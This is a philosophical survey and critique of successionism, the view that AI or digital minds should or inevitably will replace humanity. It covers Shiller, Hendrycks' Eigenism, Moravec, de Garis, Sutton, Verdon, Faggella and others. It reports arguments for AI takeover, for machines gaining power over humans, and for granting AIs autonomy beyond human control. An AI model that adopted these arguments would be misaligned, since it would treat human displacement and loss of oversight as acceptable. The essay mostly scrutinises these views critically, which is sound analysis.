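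The main difficulty is making the bargain last, because digital minds that copy themselves could soon be a huge majority of voters. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an equal basic income for everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, though they worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer consent.

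### Whether we ought to create happy beings

Shulman and Bostrom quote Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." If that is right, the third premise is false, and we would have no reason to create happy digital minds, however many there could be.

Shiller replies with a puzzle about future generations. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. People living in an overheated world a century from now may exist only because of the policies that overheated it, so if their lives are worth living, those policies didn't make them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to overheat the planet for our own convenience. So we must care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for strict person-affecting views.

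The puzzle shows at most that we shouldn't make the future worse, but Shiller needs the claim that we should make it better. Shiller gives two reasons why anyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second. First, when our choices determine who exists, we can't raise or lower the welfare of particular future people. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so a rule against choosing the worse-off one requires us to choose the other. Second, almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if benefits didn't count, we would be allowed to do very little.

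The point about mixed policies shows only that benefits have some weight. In the worked example that is enough, since even a tenth of the digital minds' welfare comes to 600 billion. The point about choosing populations is harder to answer, but one could hold that we have a duty to leave our children a decent world only if we have children. That duty would explain why overheating the planet is wrong without requiring us to have children of a different kind. Shiller could answer that somebody will inherit the Earth either way, so the duty already applies. The disagreement then depends on whether making digital minds counts as having children or as giving our children's inheritance to somebody else.

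Someone with a person-affecting view also has reason to decide early whether to create digital minds, because once they exist, their claims compete with ours. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who treats this as a reason not to create posthumans whose claims would be stronger than ours.

### People as containers

Critics of the total view often say that it treats people as containers. Torres describes utilitarians as seeing people as interchangeable containers of value, so that what matters is how much wellbeing there is, not who has it. On this view, a person who dies can be replaced by another with the same amount of wellbeing.

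This is a powerful objection to killing. If someone murdered you and then created a slightly happier person, that person's happiness wouldn't make it up to you. But Shiller doesn't propose to replace anyone who already exists, and merely possible children do seem interchangeable, at least up to a point. If a couple wait a year to conceive so that an illness can pass, they will have a different child from the one they would have had, and hardly anybody thinks they have wronged the child who was never conceived. Shiller's opponents need some other reason why artificial children shouldn't replace human children as a group, such as the value of the species itself.

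The container objection is stronger against arguments that depend on numbers. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate individual outweighing, where a single being benefits from resources far more than any human could, with collective outweighing, where a crowd benefits more in total though no member gains very much. In the worked example, each digital mind is only 20% better off than a human, and most of the 120-to-1 advantage comes from the size of the crowd. Someone who denies that small advantages to many individuals always add up can agree that the total is larger without accepting that it settles what we should do.

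### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, the trillion digital minds are a better outcome than the 10 billion humans as long as each digital mind has a welfare above 0.05, a hundredth of a human's. Parfit called this sort of result the "repugnant conclusion." For any population of excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better on this view.

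In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) applies a version of this argument to AIs. He compares a billion humans who live joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs that have just enough minor comforts to prefer staying switched on. He argues that if utilitarians would choose the AIs, they have a reason to "repeal and replace" humanity, perhaps just by standing aside while economic competition erodes human influence.

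Shiller can avoid the repugnant conclusion. His thesis applies only to creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and he doesn't commit to the total view or any other account of why future wellbeing matters. The repugnant conclusion is false on the average view, which still favours replacement in the worked example. So rejecting the repugnant conclusion rules out replacing humanity with a vast number of mediocre digital lives, but not with better ones.

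### Eigenism

Hendrycks tries to block replacement more generally, by giving up the idea that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. On Eigenism, an agent or a community should maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

where *w* is an individual's wellbeing and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how closely that individual is connected to the agent's or community's own "pattern." Egoism sets *c* at 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else, while utilitarianism sets it at 1 for everyone. Eigenism falls in between, so your child counts for more than a stranger but the stranger still counts.

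The pattern consists of information, such as memories, relationships, laws and shared history. Hendrycks compares it to a mosaic. An individual gets credit for the information it carries, and *c* is that credit divided by the information in the whole pattern.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, determines how much credit each individual gets. Individuals arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add to what is already there, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If three people share a memory, only the first to arrive adds it. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Someone who is the only carrier of a memory gets all the credit for it.

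This limits what large numbers can achieve. Suppose the newcomers share only generic tiles with us, such as language and common knowledge, and that these make up a fraction *g* of our pattern. Since the newcomers have to divide a fixed amount of credit, their total contribution can't exceed *g* times the welfare of each, even if there are infinitely many of them. They also take some of that credit from the people already here. Hendrycks calculates that adding *M* newcomers to *N* existing people changes the community's score by about

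M/(N + M) × g × (newcomers' welfare − existing people's welfare)

If the newcomers are barely happy, as the hundred trillion AIs would be, the last bracket is negative and adding them makes things worse. But Shiller's successors would be happier than we are, so the bracket is positive and adding them makes things better.

Replacing us, unlike adding to us, would destroy the tiles that only humans carry. In the worked example, if *g* is 20%, the score before replacement is 1 × 5 = 5, because the humans carry the whole pattern. Afterwards only the generic tiles are left, and the score is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Under Eigenism, replacement would be justified only if the successors carried more than five-sixths of our pattern.

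However, the formula does not cap how much welfare can add to the score. If each successor had a welfare of 30, the score after replacement would be 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the formula would favor replacement. Hendrycks claims that the Shapley measure "prevents replacement," but this is true only if the successors are not too happy or have almost nothing in common with us. Shiller expects creatures with lives much closer to optimal than ours, and Shulman and Bostrom speculate that we might be able to design digital minds with pleasures beyond any a human brain can produce, so the gap in welfare could be very large.

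Eigenism has other problems. A person with few ties and ordinary opinions counts for less in the community's score than someone distinctive and well connected, which many people will find unfair. The formula also measures value only from the standpoint of whoever applies it. A community of digital minds that had little in common with us could use it to conclude that humans hardly matter. Hendrycks hopes to prevent this by giving AIs long, private histories with particular people, so that an AI that lost those people would lose part of itself.

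### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

All of this assumes that digital minds can have welfare. Shiller argues briefly that they could be conscious. If neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then the right arrangement of those parts would act just as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it had experiences like ours. Shiller admits that this is debatable and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know. But the doubt doesn't settle the moral question, since someone who opposes replacement only because they think machines can't feel would have to reconsider if machines turned out to have feelings.

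Successors without consciousness might still satisfy desires or acquire knowledge, and some philosophers think such things are good for us apart from how they feel. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) allows that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences and yet have strong desires. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that satisfied desires or knowledge would be worth much without consciousness. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if the sleepwalker gained encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

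Erler is responding to the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who propose artificial successors as a fallback in case a catastrophe ends humanity. They stand by the proposal but say they don't want to use our imperfection as a reason to hasten our extinction. Doubts about whether the successors would be conscious are a much weaker objection to a fallback than to Shiller's proposal. If the machines felt nothing, the fallback would have wasted some money, whereas Shiller's proposal would have given up a future full of conscious people.

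The 0.8% threshold also assumes that digital minds would have no welfare if things went wrong, but they could be conscious and miserable. Shiller assumes that we could design them to be happy, which doesn't mean that anyone would. Shulman and Bostrom describe how competition could drive digital minds' wages down to the cost of running them, while their owners kept erasing obsolete minds to make room for new ones. Suppose success means a trillion lives at 6 and failure means a trillion lives at −6. The humans' 50 billion is equivalent to 0.05 for each digital mind, so the total view now favours replacement only if

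6p − 6(1 − p) > 0.05

where *p* is the chance of success. That requires a *p* of more than about 50.4%.

Waiting would help with both problems, since people could study digital minds before giving up anything they couldn't get back. On the total view, waiting would sacrifice some value, but little by longtermists' own figures. Torres cites an estimate that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people per century. A century's loss would be one part in ten trillion of 10⁵⁸ lives.

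## The argument from cosmic evolution and inevitability

Some writers on AI think waiting is not an option because nobody can make everyone wait. They see machines as the next stage of an evolution that began long before humans, and they expect them to take over whether or not anyone shows that machines would make better use of the planet. Larry Page's "next step" in cosmic evolution and Elon Musk's bootloader metaphor are short versions of this idea, which the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Richard Sutton, and the physicist Guillaume Verdon have set out at greater length.

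### Moravec's artificial children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec points out that people pass on both their genes and a growing store of knowledge kept in their heads, in libraries and in computers. This culture still needs human bodies, but machines do more of the work every year. Moravec expects machines to one day maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA would be "out of a job." He calls the result a "postbiological" world, where cultural change has pushed humanity aside and our artificial offspring have taken over.

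Moravec thinks this would be good, partly because our genetic and cultural inheritances fit together badly. A person's genes usually survive in their relatives, while much of what the person learned is lost when they die. In a New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's description of humans as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture." As a remedy, Moravec proposes moving minds into machines, including the minds of dolphins and elephants. The successors he envisions are therefore transformed humans and other animals, as well as robots built from scratch.

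At times Moravec has left room for ordinary people. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a long retirement for humanity, which would live on taxes from fully automated companies. Robots would have no vote, and their makers would design them to enjoy serving people and want to obey the law. People could improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their income, their vote and their legal standing as a human, and leave Earth for good.

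Two years later Moravec told Charles Platt, in an interview published in Wired as *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), that an automated company might go out of business and leave its research division running in space with nobody in charge. The machines there would evolve quickly and eventually want to use Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless."

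When Platt called this our demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He was using "humanity" in the broad sense, and what he predicted would still be terminal extinction in the narrow sense.

Moravec is also unclear about how much choice we have. He told Platt that people like himself are "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder." But in stating the goal of *Mind Children*, he argues that natural selection can't see ahead, whereas we now partly can and can use this foresight to guide evolution. If so, people who want *Homo sapiens* to survive can try to guide it too.

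### De Garis and the people who would fight

De Garis asked in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) who or what would be the dominant species on this planet, and called for a world conference on the question. His book *The Artilect War* followed in 2005. An "artilect," short for "artificial intellect," is a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. De Garis expects humanity to split into three camps over whether to build one. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent that, and Cyborgs, or Cyborgists, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

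In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis writes that Cosmists would consider it a "cosmic tragedy" to freeze evolution at the human level. In a later paper with the same title, he lists more of their arguments. Some are about value: human concerns look pathetic beside a universe billions of years old, and building gods would satisfy a religious impulse in people who have no religion. The others are that building these gods is inevitable, because curiosity is in our genes, the robot industry will become too big to stop, and neither the United States nor China can risk letting the other build better robot soldiers.

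The Terrans reply that artilects might come to see us as pests, and that nobody could predict what such complicated machines would do. They also think the Cosmists are selfish for gambling with everyone's lives. De Garis expects the Terrans to attack before the machines become too strong, which would start a war that kills billions.

His figures for the machines' powers deserve less weight than the politics. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second to estimate the brain's speed at 10¹⁶ bits per second. An asteroid-sized artilect might reach 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's speed. But this is only raw speed, as he acknowledges, and someone would still have to make the machine intelligent. He also thought that by about 2020 a handheld device could store a trillion trillion bits, but no such device exists.

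De Garis is ambivalent about Cosmism, though he is easy to mistake for a Cosmist. In the 2001 draft he calls himself "schizophrenic" on the question. The prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe, which keeps him working on artificial brains, but he is terrified of where the work may lead.

De Garis often asks his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. The vote usually splits between 60/40 and 40/60. This is a problem for the argument from human nature, since he writes that artilects are inevitable "because we will choose to do it," and about half of his listeners choose not to. Artilects also aren't inevitable if the Terrans have a chance of winning the war. A Cosmist could answer that the half who refuse don't matter unless they can stop the other half, and Sutton's argument begins with a reason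 to think they can't.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards, and he has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In June 2023 he took part in a panel discussion in Toronto. There, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, for us to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. About two weeks later he gave a conference keynote entitled "AI Succession," which appears in fishpoint's copy of his list of talks. In 2025 he set out the case for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

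1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because augmented humans count as successors and the argument is about who holds power, not who stays alive. It could be true in a world where eight billion ordinary people live comfortably but make no important decisions.

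He calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen." If each step instead had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66% (0.9⁴). Succession would then be likely, but a roughly one-in-three chance of avoiding it would be well worth working for.

Countries have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government, so Sutton needs the stronger claim that no agreement could hold back AI. De Garis's point about military rivalry supports this claim, because a country risks much more by letting a rival get ahead in weapons than by replacing a refrigerant. An agreement would also have to hold in every country and every decade, because a single success in building superintelligence would defeat it.

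The steps about research look strong, and AI's progress since 2023 has made them stronger. Sutton and Patel discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from its own experience and surpassed AlphaGo, which was already better than any human at Go. Sutton says AlphaZero did better because it used no human knowledge. There is no obvious reason why a machine that learns this way would stop improving at the level of its makers.

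The claim that intelligence brings power is the most doubtful. Its best support is that humans control what happens to gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. Among humans, though, power depends heavily on wealth, office and numbers, and brilliant physicists take orders from politicians who know far less physics. Moravec's retirement plan is meant to keep humans in charge of more intelligent robots in just this way, with votes, taxes and robots that like their work.

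Sutton could stress the words "over time." An arrangement like Moravec's has to keep working while the machines get more capable, and Moravec agreed with Platt that it was unstable. This is a good answer, but it makes the conclusion less useful, because something bound to happen eventually might happen in 50 years or in 50,000. People who could delay it for 50,000 years would have good reason to try.

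### From "it will happen" to "think positively"

Patel accepts all four steps and the conclusion but is much more worried about the forecast than Sutton is.

Sutton treats whether succession is inevitable and whether it is good as separate questions. After the four steps, he says that the outcome could be good, less good or bad. He then encourages people to "think positively about it" and gives separate reasons for doing so. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he thinks building an intelligent one would be a great success. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars to life and is now moving on to designed beings. He calls the current state of the world "pretty bad" and argues that humans should therefore be open to change. He also argues that they shouldn't feel entitled to the future just because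 they were here first.

He needs these reasons because the inevitability of succession is no reason to approve of it. Everyone dies, which is a reason to make plans but not to welcome death. If succession is inevitable and bad, we should be sad about it, delay it if we can and try to get good terms. Inevitability does matter in other ways, because nobody can have a duty to prevent what they can't prevent, and a hopeless war against the Cosmists would kill billions of people for nothing.

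A better argument from inevitability is that humans may eventually die out even if nothing replaces us. People who oppose succession may be imagining that we could otherwise carry on for ever. Moravec told Platt that sooner or later "something big will come along that we cannot deal with", such as an incurable disease, a comet or a change in the Sun. If the choice were between leaving successors and leaving nothing, many opponents would choose successors. But we don't face that choice yet, and might not for a very long time. In the meantime, Moravec's point supports having successors ready and being particular about what they are like, but not hurrying or giving up our own place while we can still keep it.

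One of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession is that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, but people could celebrate that without handing anything over to machines. His point about cosmic history depends on a contrast between replication and design. Parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas Sutton thinks we will understand the intelligence we design and so be able to change it. Today's AI developers train their systems instead of specifying how they think, and Patel describes the results as "entities we don't fully understand." De Garis expects engineers to evolve artilects, which is why his Terrans find them unpredictable. If machines take over before anyone understands them, succession will happen without the transition from replication to design that Sutton wants to celebrate.

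Even if the transition to a new stage is real, it could be bad. A plague that killed every animal on Earth would also start a new stage. Sutton asks us to take the universe's point of view, but the universe doesn't have one, so somebody has to decide which stages are improvements.

Patel answers the point about the state of the world with the example of Russians in the 1900s, who had every reason to want change but still had reason to ask what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton agrees that we should try to make the future good, but thinks we should accept the limits of our control and work towards local goals, such as looking after our families. Earlier in the conversation, he points out that most people have little influence, even over their own governments. That's true of each person separately, but people have more influence together because governments need workers, soldiers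 and taxpayers. People would lose most of that collective influence if machines could do all the work.

The warning about entitlement applies at least as much to the people building AI. Sutton thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, but whoever creates superintelligence makes a choice about the future for everyone, including the people who voted no at de Garis's lectures.

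### Entropy as a guide to what we should want

Verdon co-founded the computing company Extropic and helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up AI and technological growth as much as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's introduction to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos," a pseudonym that Forbes later traced to Verdon. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a line from the Beff Jezos account describing e/acc as building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us."

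Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with "dissipative adaptation," the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless). Life does this well, and intelligence helps life do it better. Verdon sees capitalism as a further form of intelligence that finds and uses energy for a whole civilisation. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up. The movement holds that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars, so it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate."

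Verdon cites a result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, that is real but weaker than his inference requires. In its simplest form, it compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(process) / P(reverse) = e^S

where S is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why logs turn into smoke and smoke doesn't turn into logs.

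Verdon's claim is about different futures, not about one future and its reverse. To compare two processes A and B, we divide one equation by the other:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(S_A − S_B) × P(A's reverse) / P(B's reverse)

Suppose A produces 5 more units of entropy than B. The first factor is then about 148 in A's favour. But if A's reverse is 1,000 times less likely than B's, B is nearly seven times as likely as A. So the future that produces more entropy isn't necessarily the more likely one. For example, a wooden table in a kitchen usually doesn't burn, even though burning would produce far more entropy than standing there.

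Even if the universe did tend towards more entropy production through ever greater intelligence, it wouldn't follow that we should help. Stars turn free energy into entropy on an enormous scale without any minds, and a forest fire does it faster than a forest. Hardly anyone would call the fire an improvement, and Verdon presumably wouldn't either, since he moves from entropy to "utility" when he describes what civilisation should produce. In a comment under the notes, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish newer living things. That would be terrible advice even if the doctor were right about the biology.

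Verdon gives his best reply, a practical one, in an interview, Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Verdon says that consciousness is precious and that we should feel responsible for spreading it, since he thinks it will die out if it doesn't grow. This argument assumes that consciousness is valuable and uses physics only to work out how to preserve it. That is much better than deriving the value from physics, but it makes growth a means to an end, so growth that destroyed what we value would be a failure. The dispute is over whether losing *Homo sapiens* would be such a failure.

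Evolution is no better than entropy as a guide to value. Verdon cites Fisher's theorem to show why variety and competition are useful. According to the theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each, the other half leave three, and offspring take after their parents. Average fitness is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters are of the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. The arithmetic is the same for inventors as for bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic, because "fitness" here means only leaving descendants.

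In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec calls Darwinian selection "the final arbiter" among superintelligences in space. He expects parasites to appear and entities that fall behind to be eaten, perhaps including many humans who leave Earth too late. He hopes that decency will survive because immortal beings with long memories will prefer trustworthy partners. But a good reputation is worth protecting only among those whose business or opinion matters, and humans on Earth might have nothing that such beings want.

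The winners would not be safe either. In a passage that Robin Hanson (2000) posted to a mailing list, Moravec warns that long-run survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing." If so, selection may strip our successors of whatever made them worth having, just as it may get rid of us. Fridman put a related worry to Verdon, citing Hendrycks. Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process, but fears that it will favour AIs over humans and drive us extinct. The two start from much the same forecast, so the forecast can't explain Verdon's optimism.

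### What the comparison with children supports

Moravec calls intelligent machines our children, and Sutton says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. The comparison holds in some ways. Good parents hope their children will do better than they did, and they don't try to plan their children's whole lives. If AIs turned out to have moral status, it might also be wrong to keep them under our control forever, just as it would be wrong to do this to a grown child.

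Moravec's claim that robots would no more mean our extinction than children do is false of *Homo sapiens*, even if it is true of humanity in the broad sense. Children continue the species, whereas after a machine takeover there may be no humans left. Children also don't usually cause their parents' deaths, which would have happened anyway, and if they hastened those deaths we would call it murder.

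Being related to someone also doesn't guarantee that they will behave well. Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggests treating AIs as sensible parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm without dictating their careers. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts it, but says this doesn't stop us from giving our children a good education. He seems right, and the education matters more for machines, which have only what their makers and training give them, than for children, who are born with human emotions.

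According to the abstract of Moravec's *Robot* (1999), intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and so can be seen as children of our minds. Shared values would make the comparison reassuring, but nobody knows how to guarantee them. De Garis considers the hope that artilects would respect us as their parents and replies that we couldn't be certain of it. He points out that we swat mosquitoes without a thought, even though a mosquito is a miracle of engineering.

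Most people also aren't the parents in this analogy, since only a small number of researchers and companies are building advanced AI. Creating an AI doesn't give it a claim to what belongs to everyone else. Sutton remarks that kinship with AIs is "our choice", but deciding to call them family won't make them treat us any better.

Verdon makes an evolutionary version of the comparison, arguing that if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks," we would never have existed. We can be glad that we exist, but that gave our ancestors no reason to welcome us at their own expense. Both branches of a fork can also survive. In the Patel interview, Sutton cites the Neanderthals as a species that gave rise to ours. They were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors, and they died out after our species reached their territory.

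### Whether Sutton and Verdon want humans gone

When Fridman asked Verdon in late 2023 whether AI would replace humans, Verdon came fairly close to denying it. He said humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and he said of these people and AI with no biological basis that "both will coexist." He compared the way markets shape AI to the way people turned wolves into dogs, and he spoke of a responsibility to the future humans that a larger civilisation could support.

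Verdon is predicting coexistence, though, not committing to it. In the same answer, he said the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter leads to the most growth. He thinks humans plus AI would be a powerful combination, and it isn't clear to him that AI alone would outperform it. If AI alone did outperform it, nothing in his principles would favour keeping humans. His stated lack of allegiance to biology suggests a position close to extinction neutrality, combined with optimism that the question won't arise.

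Sutton's public statements and recent work are harder to place because they would fit either coexistence or replacement. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports a keynote in which he urged people to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." He also recommended "decentralized cooperation," in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

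In the interview with Patel, he says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and calls this a very important point. This is the closest he comes to ruling anything out. That condition excludes killing people or forcing them to upload, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable because nobody can speak for humanity as a whole. On that argument, succession would happen to people who object as well as to people who agree.

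Moravec met the same problem when Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress. "They'll get used to it!" he said at first, then explained that the market would give everyone a choice. People could decide whether to buy a robot to clean the house, and later whether to upgrade to one that learns and then to one that claims to be conscious. Each purchase would be voluntary, but none would be a decision to hand over the planet, and somebody who never bought a robot would end up in the same world as everyone else. If Sutton's condition covers such people too, he should oppose any succession they reject, even though his argument implies that nobody could prevent it.

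## What would make a successor worth having

Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession but requires very little of the machines that would succeed us. Other people who could accept being replaced would hand the world to some AIs and try to keep it from others, so it matters which qualities they require and whether anyone could tell if a machine had them.

### Faggella's worthy successor

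Daniel Faggella runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how businesses use AI, and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. He calls the right kind of replacement a "worthy successor." Sutner and Ajao, who interviewed him for the trade publisher TechTarget, quote him describing an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value."

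The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value comes with ability. Faggella gave a reason to expect this in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with Koetsier. He said that people experience far more richness in life than an amino acid does, and he presumes that there is as much richness above us as there is between the amino acid and us. This is weak evidence. Amino acids presumably experience nothing, so experience must have begun somewhere between them and us, and a process that started it could also go on to produce beings without it.

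Faggella judges a successor by more than its ability. Wired reported that at an event in June 2025 he named two essential traits, consciousness and "autopoiesis." Autopoiesis means self-creation, and he uses it for the ability to keep evolving and generating new experiences.

He often explains the aim with an image, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In it, consciousness is a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity is the torch now carrying it. If AI could spread the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value we could never dream of, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

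The torch image makes our disappearance seem harmless, since nobody mourns a torch whose flame has passed safely to another. But lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first, so the image by itself supports only the creation of conscious successors, which people with the coexistence view also want. To get from creating successors to a world without humans, Faggella needs either Shiller's argument about resources or a forecast.

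He told Sutner and Ajao that humanity would probably fade out soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. He doubted we would have much control over this, but thought we might manage "a nice way of bowing out."

Faggella told Koetsier that he would love to play a part in a world of godlike intelligences, but doesn't expect to be any use to them, just as goldfinches are no use in deciding criminal law. The best we could hope for, he thinks, is that they upload us into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. There we would enjoy a trillion years of bliss, in more varieties than we have words for, while perhaps six hours passed on Earth. That would mean running our minds about 1.5 million billion times faster than they run now. Faggella calls this charity, and it would end when the great intelligence found a productive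 use for the hardware.

It would be odd to call a successor morally superior if it begrudged us a sugar cube's worth of computing hardware. Faggella could reply that if six hours of computing can hold a trillion years of our lives, it can also hold a great deal of the successor's life, so giving us the hardware would be a larger sacrifice than it sounds. But a successor with galaxies to settle could presumably find as much hardware elsewhere.

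### The San Francisco and New York symposia

Faggella has held at least two invitation-only events about worthy successors. The first took place in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream* summarises Wired's report of it and quotes Faggella, who wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI." As the organiser, Faggella had reason to exaggerate, and the claim about philosophers is hard to believe. It is safer to conclude only that a well-connected group of AI founders and thinkers came.

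The evidence is better for the second event, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, because Samuel attended it. According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't check who the other attendees were or how senior they were.

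The guests also disagreed with one another. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he hoped AI would work out how to merge with humans, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. The AIs had been trained on human writing, he said, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

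Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are interested in it, but not that they accept it, since people also go to events out of curiosity or to argue, as Carson did. An Anthropic employee's attendance doesn't commit the company to anything either.

### What others would ask for

Scott Alexander is much less eager than Faggella to see humans replaced, but he doesn't rule it out. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes two possible futures. In the happy one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The newcomers have political squabbles, put up monuments and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

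Based on these, he would want a successor to be conscious, because a future without consciousness might be a total loss. He would be more willing to accept a society of distinct individuals than a hive mind. He would also want the successor to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would arise in almost any capable AI, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics. Music might not, because it seems to be a side effect of how human brains work, and intensive training for one goal could remove it.

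Alexander thinks a successor could have all of this and still be unacceptable. Suppose an alien fleet is coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours. If we could beat them with a computer virus, nearly everyone would want to, and Alexander bets that even Larry Page would. He attributes this to the aliens violating our rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force.

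Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a 2018 post when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later essay on the post, describes such an AI as valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano treats building such an AI as a plan B, well behind building AI that is aligned with us.

He sets a precise and demanding standard. An unaligned AI is a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

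0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

so a good successor has to achieve more than nine-tenths of what an aligned AI would. Christiano also separates two questions that Faggella's flame runs together. One is whether an AI can be harmed, and so deserves moral concern. The other is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A machine might be capable of suffering, and deserve our protection for that reason, while having dreadful plans for the galaxy.

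Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, ask less of successors because they propose them only as a fallback. If a slow disaster such as irreversible climate change or an incurable virus made our extinction unavoidable, they would want us to save part of what is valuable about us. They suggest humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl to take her place. The robots would receive people's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, with the worst human tendencies left out.

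Such heirs should be "at least" conscious or rational, so consciousness is desirable but not essential. The robots might behave morally without moral feelings. They might even restart life from chemicals and steer evolution back towards beings like us, making them caretakers as much as successors.

Some people who otherwise reject replacement find this kind of fallback appealing. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the idea that we should choose an AI successor over our own descendants because the AI would be "better," but accepts that trying to build a worthy successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

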